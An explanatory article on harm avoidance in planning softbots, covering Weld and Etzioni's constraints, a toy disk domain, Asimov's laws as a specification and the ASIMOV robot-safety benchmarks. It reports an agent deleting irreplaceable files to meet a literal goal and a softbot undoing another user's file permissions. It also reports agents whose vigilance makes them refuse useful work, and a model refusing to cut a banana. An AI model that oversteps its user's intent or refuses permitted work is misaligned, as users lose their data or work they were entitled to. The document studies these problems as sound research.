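# Harm avoidance in softbots and classical planning

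## Planning agents and the problem of unwanted changes

A softbot (short for "software robot") is a program that acts by issuing commands, such as those of a Unix shell, and senses by reading their output. In the early 1990s, researchers began to build softbots that plan, which means that the user states a goal and the program works out which commands will achieve it. Harm avoidance, in this setting, is the problem of keeping such a program from doing damage while pursuing the goal. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, illustrate the problem with a softbot whose user tells it to reduce disk utilization below 90%. The softbot succeeds, but it deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of typeset documents) without first copying them to tape.

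The planner in this story has no bug. Etzioni and Weld (1994) tell the same story in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* and explain it by what planning algorithms guarantee. A planner is sound if every plan it outputs achieves the goal, given certain explicit assumptions, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Both properties concern only the goal. Many plans may free the disk space, each with different side effects, and a sound planner may return any of them. Completeness can make matters worse, because a complete planner will find a plan that destroys someone's thesis if there is no other way to free the space. Etzioni and Weld therefore consider the softbot's ability to plan its greatest danger.

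*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state of the world that results from executing a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Side effects may be good, bad or indifferent. The paper notes that planning research seems to have overlooked goals that leave out part of what the user wants. It suggests this is because people usually design planning problems by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. For example, a block-stacking problem that describes only blocks cannot represent damage to anything else.

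There is a lot to break in Unix, and people who wrote programs for it met the problem early. The Unix Consultant, built at Berkeley in the 1980s, answered questions about the operating system in plain English. In a message to a Unix mailing list, Arens, one of its developers, quoted a passage from the group's 1984 article that describes an imaginary "naive interface". A user mentions that he is trying to get more disk space, and the interface tells him to type "rm *", which would destroy all his files. This answer meets the literal request, but to prefer a better one, such as advice to delete the files he does not need, the interface would have to infer that he has goals he did not state and that these limit which answers are useful to him.

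KIP, the Consultant's planner, partly addressed this problem. *Expressing Concern* (Luria, 1987) distinguishes a user's goals from her interests, which are general states that KIP assumes matter to her. For example, KIP assumes that she has an interest in preserving the contents of her files, and when a plan threatens that interest, it infers the goal of preserving the contents of the particular file at risk. A Unix expert gave KIP a list of likely conflicts, each with a degree of concern. KIP disregards a low concern. For a moderate one, it can give the user the plan with a warning, and for a high one, it repairs the plan or looks for another. When a user asks how to move a file named paul to a file named mary, the Consultant gives the command "mv paul mary" and adds that if mary already exists, it will be deleted.

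That warning works because a human being still has to type the command. A softbot types it for her.

### States, actions and plans

Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal when the starting situation is fully known, effects are certain and only the agent changes the world. Its basic unit is the fluent, a fact that actions can make true or false, such as "paper.tex exists". A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment; any fluent outside the set is false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can execute it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false.

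In the simplest formalism, STRIPS, a planning problem consists of a set of fluents *F*, an initial state *I*, a set of actions *A* and a goal *G*, which is itself a set of fluents. Each action *a* comes with a precondition list Pre(*a*), an add list Add(*a*) and a delete list Del(*a*). Executing *a* in state *s* gives the new state

δ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*), provided that Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*.

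Applying an action removes from the state the fluents it makes false, then adds those it makes true. Fluents in neither list stay as they were. A plan is a sequence of actions, executable from *I*, whose final state *s* satisfies *G* ⊆ *s*. This condition does not constrain any fluent outside *G*, so it already allows the disk accident.

Richer languages also allow conditional effects, which occur only if some further condition holds when the agent acts. For example, the command "mv paul mary" always renames paul, but it destroys an older file only if one called mary already exists. An agent can prevent this loss by making the condition false beforehand, for instance by giving the old mary another name.

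Weld and Etzioni adopt the usual assumptions of classical planning. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, and it is the sole cause of change. Actions are atomic, so nothing can happen halfway through one, and their effects are deterministic and predictable. They also require every action description to list all the fluents that the action changes, so the planner doesn't have to derive indirect consequences. A working Unix system violates most of these assumptions, since other people write to the same disk and a backup fails when the tape is full. But the assumptions simplify the problem by letting the agent compute exactly which state its plan will produce before it issues any command. The planner's own model therefore predicts the loss of the LaTeX files in the disk story, so the loss need not come from ignorance.

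### A small disk domain

A toy version of the disk problem illustrates most of what follows. It has three files, paper.tex, log.old and data.csv. All three exist at the start, and only log.old has a copy on tape. The fluents *space* ("disk use is below 90%") and *compressed* ("data.csv is compressed") are both false at the start. The agent's only goal is to make *space* true. It has five kinds of action.

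| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm(f) | exists(f) | space | exists(f) |
| backup(f) | exists(f) | on-tape(f) | nothing |
| compress(data.csv) | exists(data.csv), not compressed | compressed, space | nothing |
| uncompress(data.csv) | exists(data.csv), compressed | nothing | compressed, space |
| retrieve(f) | on-tape(f), not exists(f) | exists(f) | space |

Strict STRIPS does not allow negated preconditions, but adding them is routine. The model is coarse because it does not count bytes. It assumes that any one deletion or compression frees enough room and that any one retrieval or decompression fills the disk again.

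Any one of four commands reaches the goal by itself. There are also infinitely many longer plans, because the agent can compress and uncompress files any number of times, but the two that matter here copy a file to tape before deleting it.

| Plan | Changes besides *space* | What the user is left with |
|---|---|---|
| rm(paper.tex) | paper.tex gone | no copy anywhere |
| rm(data.csv) | data.csv gone | no copy anywhere |
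| rm(log.old) | log.old gone | a copy on tape |
| compress(data.csv) | data.csv compressed | all files, one of them awkward to read |
| backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex) | paper.tex on tape and gone from disk | a copy on tape |
| backup(data.csv), rm(data.csv) | data.csv on tape and gone from disk | a copy on tape |

A user would resent rm(paper.tex), and very likely rm(data.csv). She would hardly notice rm(log.old) or the compression. The two backup plans fall somewhere in between, depending on how soon she needs the file. All six are correct answers for a sound planner. The common preference for short plans does not help, because it leaves the four single commands tied, two of them destructive, and ranks the backup plans last.

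### Causal links and threats

The planners that Weld and Etzioni had in mind build a plan backwards from the goal. They are called partial-order planners because they leave the order of the steps open until something forces a choice. As Younes (2003) describes in *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, the planner begins with two dummy actions, a start whose effects are the initial conditions and an end whose preconditions are the goal. It then finds and repairs flaws in this empty plan until none remain.

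One kind of flaw is an open condition, a precondition that no step yet supplies. The planner repairs it by choosing an action, new or already in the plan, that makes the condition true, and it records the choice as a causal link. For example, a link from backup(f) to retrieve(f) labelled on-tape(f) means that the plan relies on the backup for the tape copy that the retrieval requires. The other kind of flaw is a threat, an action that would make the linked condition false and could fall between the two steps the link connects. The planner can move the threatening action before the link's first step ("demotion") or after its last ("promotion"). If the threatening effect is conditional, the planner can also ensure that the effect's condition is false.

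Suppose the user of the disk domain asks for *space* and on-tape(paper.tex). The planner might choose rm(paper.tex) to free the space and backup(paper.tex) to make the tape copy. The backup needs the file to exist, which is true at the start, so a causal link labelled exists(paper.tex) runs from the start to the backup. The deletion threatens this link because it makes exists(paper.tex) false and nothing yet prevents it from happening before the backup. Demotion is impossible because no step can precede the start. The planner therefore orders the deletion after the backup, so a copy of the file remains on tape.

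When the goal is *space* alone, as it was originally, the same planner chooses rm(f) to achieve it, leaving open which file f stands for. That step requires exists(f). Three facts in the initial state match, exists(paper.tex), exists(log.old) and exists(data.csv), and nothing in the problem favours one over another. Suppose the planner picks the first. It then checks for threats and finds none, because no remaining step relies on paper.tex. The plan has no flaws, so the planner returns it.

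A partial-order planner already checks whether an action would make a condition false, but only for conditions its own plan depends on. In the two-part goal, it protected paper.tex only while the backup needed the file. Weld and Etzioni propose a dont-disturb constraint, which at its core applies the same sort of check to conditions the user wants left alone, whether or not any step uses them.

### Harm, detection and conflict

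Three questions help to compare such proposals: what counts as harm, how the agent detects it in advance, and what yields when avoiding harm conflicts with reaching the goal. They correspond to the first three of four that Weld and Etzioni ask at the head of their paper. (The fourth is when an agent should prevent a human from harming herself.)

One way to limit harm is to count changes. Klassen and colleagues define a plan that changes as few fluents outside the goal as possible, and say that this count is not meant to identify the harmful ones. In the disk domain, deleting paper.tex changes one fluent besides *space*, the same number as compressing data.csv, while backing paper.tex up before deleting it changes two. The count therefore ranks deletion without a backup above deletion with one. A rule against deleting any file that has no tape copy does better, because it excludes rm(paper.tex)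 and rm(data.csv) and allows the other four plans. But it would also let the agent move a chapter to tape an hour before its author has to print it, and it would protect data.csv even if anyone could download the file again in a minute. The model has no fluent for "replaceable" or "needed today", so somebody has to supply that knowledge, and Weld and Etzioni point out that users may differ in what they regard as harm.

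An agent can't reliably detect harmful actions from a list of dangerous commands, because a command's effects depend on the state in which it runs. The command rm does no lasting damage to log.old, but it does to paper.tex unless backup(paper.tex) has run first. A ban on rm would therefore rule out good plans, and it would miss "mv paul mary", which can also destroy a file. The agent has to judge each action by its effects in the state where it will execute it. Under the classical assumptions it has the information to do so, and the difficulty is the amount of computation. Luria considered it very inefficient to search through every possible conflict between a plan's effects and a user's goals, so KIP relied on an expert's list of likely conflicts. As a result, KIP can overlook a conflict the expert never thought of. Weld and Etzioni reject two more general methods because they also require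 too much computation. Proving in a full temporal logic that each action is harmless is intractable. With a utility function, which ranks all states of the world from better to worse, the agent must find the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case it must examine every plan to do so.

In the disk domain, the goal does not conflict with avoiding harm, because harmless plans are available. If log.old is already off the disk, the compress command is missing and the tape drive is broken, only rm(paper.tex) and rm(data.csv) reach the goal, and an unrestricted planner will carry out one of them. Weld and Etzioni hold that an agent should refuse a request to free space if the only way to do it is to delete valuable LaTeX files. They do not require refusal for every unwanted change. If the agent compresses data.csv, the user might like the file back in its old form afterwards,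 but uncompress would make *space* false again. In this case they give the user's goal priority over their restore constraint, which requires the agent to clean up after itself. When KIP could find no acceptable plan, it could still suggest a faulty one with caveats and leave the decision to the user. A softbot can do the same only if it asks before it acts.

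## Asimov's three laws as a specification

Weld and Etzioni took their title from the three laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov first published in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to stand by while one comes to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

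Asimov wanted plots for his stories, and he was relieved to find the three laws ambiguous enough to keep providing them. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) still analyses the laws as a design, because Clarke thinks they influence working roboticists and software developers, if only subconsciously.

A specification has to settle which of two available actions a machine should take. The laws do this by ranking. For any course of action *a*, let *H*(*a*) be the harm to humans that it causes or fails to prevent, *D*(*a*) the extent to which it disobeys orders, and *S*(*a*) the damage to the robot. The robot prefers *a* to *b* if

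*H*(*a*) < *H*(*b*), or
*H*(*a*) = *H*(*b*) and *D*(*a*) < *D*(*b*), or
*H*(*a*) = *H*(*b*), *D*(*a*) = *D*(*b*) and *S*(*a*) < *S*(*b*).

This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. No amount of obedience makes up for any increase in harm. The planner in the disk story has only *D*. The laws rank *H* above *D* without defining *H*.

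### Strict order and weighted priorities

Each law acts on Asimov's robots with a strength that varies from case to case, so in "Runaround" a higher law does not always override a lower one. A robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch a material that the humans on Mercury need from a pool that is dangerous to the robot. Under a strict ranking, Speedy should walk in, because the Second Law outranks the Third. Instead, as Clarke describes it, a weak order to approach the pool balances a strong tendency towards self-protection, and Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two are equal.

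A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why the robot gets stuck. Suppose the order pulls the robot inwards with constant strength *w*, and the danger pushes it outwards with strength *k*/*r*² at *r* metres. The two cancel at *r* = √(*k*/*w*). With *k* = 400 and *w* = 1, the robot circles at 20 metres. Making the order four times as strong reduces this to 10 metres, but no finite order brings the robot to the pool. In the story, as retold in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), the stalemate ends when a human deliberately walks into the same danger, because the First Law then outweighs everything else.

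A strict ranking would have sent Speedy straight in, but it causes other problems. Clarke observes that robots in the stories often cannot act without some risk to a human. If *H* always comes first, the smallest added risk outranks any order, and the robot is useless. It therefore has to judge how much risk is tolerable. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches a child from the path of a tractor so fast that he knocks the breath out of her, a much smaller injury than the tractor would have caused. The First Law also doesn't specify how to compare a likely minor injury to one person with an unlikely grave injury to another, so the robot must weigh harms within *H* even if the laws are strictly ranked. Nor can a ranking break a tie, such as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can reach only one. Asimov's later robots choose arbitrarily in such cases to avoid freezing.

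Designers of planning agents face the same choice between a hard constraint, which rules out any plan that violates it, and a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

### What counts as harm, and to whom

Much of Clarke's criticism concerns the words of the laws. If "harm" includes hurt feelings, a robot that can read minds will tell people what they want to hear, as one of Asimov's robots does. Whoever builds the robot can also define "human" narrowly and so remove some people from the protection of the First Law.

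The First Law's protection also depends on what the robot knows. In one of Asimov's novels, a man tells one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. The drinker dies, though neither robot has knowingly done any harm. A character concludes that the First Law forbids only harm that the robot knows about. The same limit applies to a planner. One softbot might move paper.tex to tape, and a second might then wipe the tape. If the second has no fluent for what the tape holds, both plans pass their checks even though together they destroy the file.

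The laws also treat all humans alike, so one person can countermand another's order. Clarke contrasts this with ordinary information technology, which an organisation designs chiefly for its own benefit. Neither arrangement suits a shared Unix machine very well, because a softbot there has to obey its own user without ruining other users' files.

In 1985 Asimov added a law to the original three, which places humanity as a whole above any individual. Clarke works out several others that the stories implicitly need. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, another forbids it to help build a robot that is exempt from them, and a third requires it to perform the tasks for which it was programmed. Clarke considers the growing list a warning, since each addition brings new terms to interpret and new conflicts. He expects that any real attempt to draft such laws would be a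 political process and would probably end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

One consistent counterexample, even a fictional one, is enough to show that a rule permits something its author meant to forbid. Asimov's stories cannot show how often such failures would occur in a working system. They also do not show that a narrow rule for a narrow machine, such as "never delete a file that has no copy on tape", would fail in the same way.

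Another criticism is that Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to supervise it. Some roboticists would therefore address the First Law to people, and forbid them to deploy a robot unless the combined system of humans and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards. The robot would have to respond to people according to their roles, instead of obeying everyone. It would also need enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. A robot needs less moral judgement to follow these laws, though telling people's roles apart is itself hard. The laws help little with the disk story, because requiring people to deploy only safe softbots doesn't specify how a softbot can tell a safe plan from a harmful one.

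### The inaction clause and vigilance

Clarke uses one of Asimov's stories to show the danger of implementing the First Law only in part. In the story, some people's work briefly exposes them to gamma rays, at little risk, and robots keep rescuing them unnecessarily. Officials therefore obtain robots whose First Law lacks its second half, the clause on harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. The drop alone would injure nobody, so the law would allow it, but nothing in the law would then require the robot to catch the weight.

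A softbot could do much the same by scheduling a deletion for midnight, on the grounds that it can still cancel the job, and then not cancelling it. A designer can close this gap by counting the delayed results of the agent's own actions as its doing, without imposing a general duty to rescue people.

Weld and Etzioni kept Asimov's ranking of harm avoidance above orders by giving dont-disturb constraints priority over the agent's instructions. They replaced his undefined "harm" with conditions that someone writes down in logic. Neither of their two constraints corresponds to the Third Law. Their main proposal also omits the First Law's clause about inaction, which makes no difference under their assumptions. If the agent is the only cause of change, the world stays as it is while the agent waits, so there is no harm for it to prevent. The clause matters only when other people can also act.

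They call an agent "vigilant" when it prevents a human from harming herself. They note that many computer systems already have a primitive form of vigilance, such as requiring the user to confirm that she wants to delete all her files. They suggest extending this by giving each constraint an extra argument that specifies whose actions it covers. The constraint dont-disturb(self, *C*) would restrict only the agent itself from violating condition *C*, as before. If Sam replaced self, the agent would try to stop Sam from violating *C*, and if everyone did, it would try to stop all other agents as well. The same argument in a restore constraint would make the agent clean up after Sam or after everybody.

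Weld and Etzioni then raise three objections to their own suggestion. The first is that the agent has no representation of what other users are trying to do. If Sam uncompresses data.csv to read it, an agent told to keep files compressed may compress it again while he is still reading, because it cannot tell when he has finished. The second is that users would find vigilance extremely annoying. Weld and Etzioni report no user trial to support this conjecture, but it will seem plausible to anyone who has clicked through a row of confirmation messages.

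The last objection is that an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time sensing. It can always look for more information, and there might always be some dangerous activity that it could prevent if it knew of it. Asimov's ranking seems to make this worse, because if preventing harm outranks orders, no request is important enough to justify stopping the search. A designer could cap the time the agent spends sensing, but that means accepting some risk of harm in exchange for work done, a trade that a strict ranking excludes.

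### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

In 2009, roboticists who were asked about building Asimov's laws into a machine replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote this answer and argue that it is out of date, since a robot's controller can now be a model that reads English. They call a list of such rules a constitution and put its text at the start of the model's prompt. Their main tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which takes both images and text and is now several generations old.

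The team generated most of its rules from pictures, starting with ordinary frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Gemini proposed an edit that would make a scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the edit. Gemini then invented situations and instructions for the new picture, some harmless and some harmful, and wrote rules to exclude the harmful ones. One rule forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

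This gives far too many rules, and they overlap. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes a merging procedure in which a language model considers candidate rules one at a time and rejects those that have ethical problems. If a candidate overlaps with a rule already on the list, only the more important of the two is kept. When the procedure built a list of 128 rules, it accepted about 6% of candidates. In a further step, called auto-amending, a model generates a situation in which a rule fails and rewords the rule to handle it. For example, a robot that follows the First Law to the letter might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, and an amendment about minimising harm would allow it to operate.

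The ASIMOV benchmark scores a model's "alignment" as the percentage of its verdicts on instructions that agree with those of human raters. Its questions come from the edited pictures, American hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas, and the evaluation set has 1,140 human labels. The model decides whether an instruction violates the constitution in its prompt or, if there is no constitution, whether the instruction is undesirable. In a second, adversarial mode, the prompt instructs the model to swap its notions of good and bad but still follow any constitution strictly.

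| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended 10 times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from images, merged | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended 5 times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules from images, merged and amended 10 times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

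The headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Most of the advantage over Asimov's laws comes from the adversarial mode, where a long, specific list leaves less to the model's inverted judgement. In normal mode the gap is only 2.6 points. The winning constitution is also almost 300,000 characters long, which makes it slow for a model to process and hard for a person to check. The comparison with no constitution is somewhat unfair, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question.

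Amendment improved the generated rules considerably but made Asimov's laws worse at every stage the team reports. The original laws did not reliably help either. On the hospital questions, they lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. That part of the test has only 163 human labels, so a difference of two points is three or four answers.

Undefined terms still cause problems. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution needs a model with enough common sense to interpret it, and they do not intend theirs for uses that require safety guarantees. A planner that enforces a formal constraint offers a guarantee within the limits of its model of the world, but only for conditions that someone has been able to express in its language.

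A later version of the benchmark comes closer to testing the inaction clause. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) generated short videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and asked models for the last moment when someone could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Models were worse at recognising the danger itself on video than in writing. For written scenarios, the best models from three companies identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but on video GPT-5's accuracy was 40 points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Even a perfect score would not answer Weld and Etzioni's last objection, because the models have no other work to neglect while they watch the videos.

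In July 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot's actions. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it tests whether such a model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings and asks a human when something is unclear. Google also reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work only once the area is clear. This is a modest form of watching for danger, limited to the robot's own surroundings and movements. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

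## The Unix and Internet softbots

When Weld and Etzioni proposed their constraints in 1994, their group at the University of Washington already had a working Unix softbot called Rodney. The first account of it, *Building Softbots for UNIX* by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, began circulating in November 1992. They chose Unix because it is a real environment where building and testing an agent costs little and researchers avoid problems such as noisy sensors.

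Users can ask Rodney to watch for an event, such as a new bulletin-board post containing the word "bicycle", or to enforce a condition, such as that everyone in a group can read the files in a shared directory. They can also ask it to find things and act on them. One sample request is to compress, at midnight, all files larger than 10 megabytes that nobody has modified for more than a week.

Rodney has four modules. The goal manager receives the request and calls the planner when there is something to achieve. The planner chooses the commands, and the executor sends them to the Unix shell and interprets the output. The model manager stores Rodney's information about the world and descriptions of the available actions. By the time of the report, the team had encoded more than forty Unix commands as actions with preconditions and effects, much like those in the disk domain.

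The goal manager also handles standing requests, which the planner alone could not. If a user asks Rodney to keep every file in a directory group-readable, it fixes the permissions of any file that isn't. If a co-author makes a file private to hide an unfinished draft, Rodney will make it group-readable again. Weld and Etzioni later raised this problem when discussing vigilance.

### Finding a file without changing it

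A classical planner treats any fluent missing from its state description as false. This doesn't work for Unix, because no agent has a list of all the files it can reach, and what it does know goes out of date as people rename and delete files. Etzioni and colleagues considered three ways to plan with incomplete information. The planner can prepare a branch for every contingency, but this is impractical for a remote machine whose directories it has never seen. It can guess and replan if the guess is wrong, which is reasonable for a file's permissions but not for its location. They chose the third way, which is to run some commands during planning to obtain the missing information.

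Rodney's planner uses the language UWL, which Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992) set out in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*. In UWL a proposition can be true, false or unknown. An action's effects either change the world or only add to the agent's information. For example, the command wc counts the characters, words and lines in a file, so all its effects are observations. The plan leaves their values blank until the command has run.

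Goals need the same distinction. Suppose a user asks for the file named core-dump. (A core dump is a copy of a crashed program's memory, which users often delete to save space.) If the planner treats "some file is named core-dump" as an ordinary goal, it can make the condition true by renaming paper.tex to core-dump. If the next step deletes that file, the user loses her paper. The plan is still sound, because every condition in the goal holds at the end.

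UWL prevents this by attaching one of three annotations to each subgoal.

| Annotation | What the planner may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| satisfy | achieve the condition by any means, by changing the world or by observing that it already holds | the file is readable |
| find-out | determine whether the condition holds, without changing it | the file's name is core-dump |
| hands-off | nothing that would change the condition | this object is a file |

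With find-out, Rodney has to search until it finds a file that already has the right name. Etzioni and colleagues give the general rule that when a description is meant to identify a particular object, it is a mistake to change the world so that another object fits it.

The protection depends on whoever writes the annotations. In Rodney's description of wc, the file's name and directory are marked find-out, so Rodney cannot rename or move a file in order to count its words. But the condition that the file be readable is marked satisfy, so Rodney can change the file's permissions first, which the user may not want.

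Find-out also leaves open when the description has to fit. Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, addressed this in a later action language. Keith Golden had worked on the Washington softbots before he moved to NASA. In his notation, a goal of the form *A* → *B* means that if *A* is true before the plan starts, *B* must be true after it ends. The request to delete core-dump then becomes

name(*f*) = core-dump → *f* no longer exists,

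where the left side refers to the initial state. Renaming paper.tex during the plan no longer helps, because paper.tex had a different name at the start.

The single arrow still permits too much. Golden gives the example of a user who wants a list of everyone who has sent her mail with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line, so that she can block them. A list of everyone who has ever written to her would also satisfy this goal. He therefore adds a strict version, in which *B* holds at the end if and only if *A* held at the start. For the deletion request, with *f* ranging over the files that exist at the start, the strict version also requires every other file to survive. The goal itself then rules out a large class of side effects, but only those that concern whether files exist.

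### Hands-off as a harm constraint

The third annotation, hands-off, is a hard constraint and an early form of harm constraint. Etzioni and colleagues give the example of a condition that stops Rodney from deleting any file.

In the disk domain, this condition would allow only compress(data.csv), because it forbids deleting even log.old or a file the softbot has just backed up. A softbot under this rule could never delete core dumps. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint is more flexible because its condition can include exceptions, such as one for files already on tape.

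The rule also doesn't prevent damage that leaves the file in place. One of the team's sample requests is to replace a certain string with another in every Lisp program that contains it. A wrong replacement could break all those programs, but the hands-off condition would not prevent it because no file would disappear. The user would need a further condition about the files' contents. Hands-off is also part of a goal, so somebody has to remember to include it.

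### Running commands before the plan is finished

Rodney's planner is a variant of the partial-order planners described earlier. At the start of each cycle, a function selects which steps of the unfinished plan to execute, if any. If it selects none, the planner continues as usual. If it selects a step, the executor runs the command and the planner updates its model with the results. The planner then removes the step from the plan and treats the conditions the step achieved as facts about the current state.

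When there are several ways to proceed, the planner picks one and records the rest as a choice point. If it gets stuck, it backtracks to the latest choice point that still has an untried option. In an ordinary planner, this uses only computing time, because no step of the plan has been executed yet. In Rodney, some of the abandoned steps may already have run. The published pseudo-code records each executed step on the backtracking stack but contains no instruction to reverse the step's effects.

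Executing actions during planning can make a solvable goal unreachable, as with the disk domain's two-part goal of *space* and on-tape(paper.tex). A planner that finishes before it acts puts the backup first. But if Rodney's planner begins with *space* and immediately executes rm(paper.tex), it can no longer make the tape copy. The command backup(paper.tex) needs the file to exist, and the only action that could restore the file, retrieve(paper.tex), needs the tape copy that was never made. The planner then backtracks and tries another way to free space. If it again executes its choices immediately, it may delete data.csv and then log.old, though neither deletion helps.

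Etzioni and colleagues do not specify the function that selects steps for execution, so it is unclear whether Rodney would ever have done this. They acknowledge that executing steps "plays havoc" with the planner's formal guarantees, partly because a step cannot be moved later in the plan once it has run.

XII, a more powerful planner, replaced Rodney's original one, and it too acts while it plans. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, point out that an irreversible action such as rm can make a solvable goal unsolvable. They compare this to Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man has to open one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the other door is a winning plan, so a complete planner, as usually defined, must find it. But the man can't learn which door is safe without opening one. Completeness is therefore ill-defined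 for a planner that has to act in order to learn, and they left a better definition to future work.

One precaution is to let the softbot run only observing commands, such as ls, until the plan is complete. This would have prevented the loss of paper.tex, but it would also block some searches, because an observation can have preconditions of its own. For example, the softbot may have to uncompress a file before it can search it for a word.

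The alternative is to check each command just before it runs. This works well for a rule such as "never delete a file that has no copy on tape", which the softbot can apply to one action at a time. It works less well for a requirement to restore everything at the end, because the plan may not yet include the steps that would do so.

Even checking a single command requires information. If the model contains no record of a tape copy of paper.tex, there may be no copy, or the softbot may never have looked. XII can distinguish these cases where it has made an exhaustive observation. After "ls -a" lists a directory, XII records that its model contains every file there, so any file not listed is absent. Golden and colleagues call this local closed world information. From a complete list of the files on the tape, a softbot could likewise conclude that there is no copy of paper.tex, which would be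 grounds to refuse the deletion. This conclusion holds only while the list is up to date. XII assumes that it is informed of any changes others make, and the softbot partly compensates for this assumption by giving its records an expiry time.

### Four qualities of a safe softbot

Some of this concern with avoiding harm goes back to the Unix Consultant at Berkeley. When a user asked whether rn renames files, it answered that rn is for reading news and that she needed mv. It also refused to answer some questions, such as "how do I crash the system?", because they conflicted with its own goals. Such refusals protected other users of the machine, whereas the warnings from its planner, KIP, protected the person asking.

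In their 1994 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Etzioni and Weld propose that a softbot should be "charitable", meaning that it takes a request as a hint about what the user wants instead of a complete specification. In explaining this, they cite a 1988 article by Robert Wilensky and colleagues, the Consultant's developers. Etzioni and Weld add in a footnote that it may be best to alter or refuse a request that is unethical or dangerous.

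The softbot could already ask the user questions at that time, but it did so to clarify her requests. If she tells it to send the budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU", it looks up all the Mitchells at Carnegie Mellon University and asks her to choose if there are several. If she leaves out the university, it estimates the resources needed to search the whole Internet and asks for more details if the search would take too many. The softbot could have used the same dialogue to confirm a deletion, but the article describes it only as a way to resolve ambiguity using few resources.

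The article lists four safety qualities. A safe softbot refuses to make destructive changes to the world. A tidy one leaves the world as close as possible to its original state, for example by recompressing files after a search. A thrifty one limits its use of valuable resources, and a vigilant one blocks human actions that have unintended consequences. Etzioni and Weld compare the first quality to the way a Macintosh refuses to reformat its startup disk, and argue that more powerful tools need more of this protection. The comparison works less well for a planner, because a softbot can combine many harmless-looking commands into a destructive plan, whereas the Macintosh only has to recognise one forbidden command.

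The four qualities are stated as aims, and "destructive", like Asimov's "harm", is not defined. Etzioni and Weld refer readers to their *First Law* paper for a formal version of some of the ideas, which they describe as "preliminary" and "as yet unimplemented".

### After 1994

The Washington group seems never to have reported a softbot that enforced the new constraints. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, May 1995) still listed "softbot safety systems" among the open research problems. By then Rodney had grown into the Internet Softbot, which could use remote databases and file transfer as well as the shell. It could still change files, since it compiled programs, converted documents and kept archives compressed.

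The Internet Softbot relied on many hand-written rules that made its planner prefer some options over others. These rules may have prevented harm in practice, since a programmer can make a planner try compressing files before deleting them. But such a rule expresses only a preference, so the planner will still choose a harmful option if it runs out of better ones.

The most obvious safety rule, "never delete a file that has no copy", was also technically difficult to apply, because a softbot would have to represent what a copy is. Golden reports that the Internet Softbot's action language never represented copying cleanly or accurately. It could not describe tar, the Unix command that packs files into one archive and that people commonly use for backups. Copying is hard to represent because a copy is a new object, and the planner does not automatically transfer facts about the original to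 it. If paper.tex contains chapter three, so does its copy, but somebody would have to write this down as an effect of copying, and do the same for every other property.

Golden's solution is an effect called frame(*x*, *y*), which means that whatever was true of *x* before the action is true of *y* afterwards, except where the action's description specifies otherwise. The description of the compression program gzip then needs to include only that the output is compressed and has a different size. A planner using such a language could infer that a compressed backup still contains the chapter. The simplified backup action in the disk domain avoids the problem by treating on-tape(f) as a single fluent, which assumes that the tape holds a good copy.

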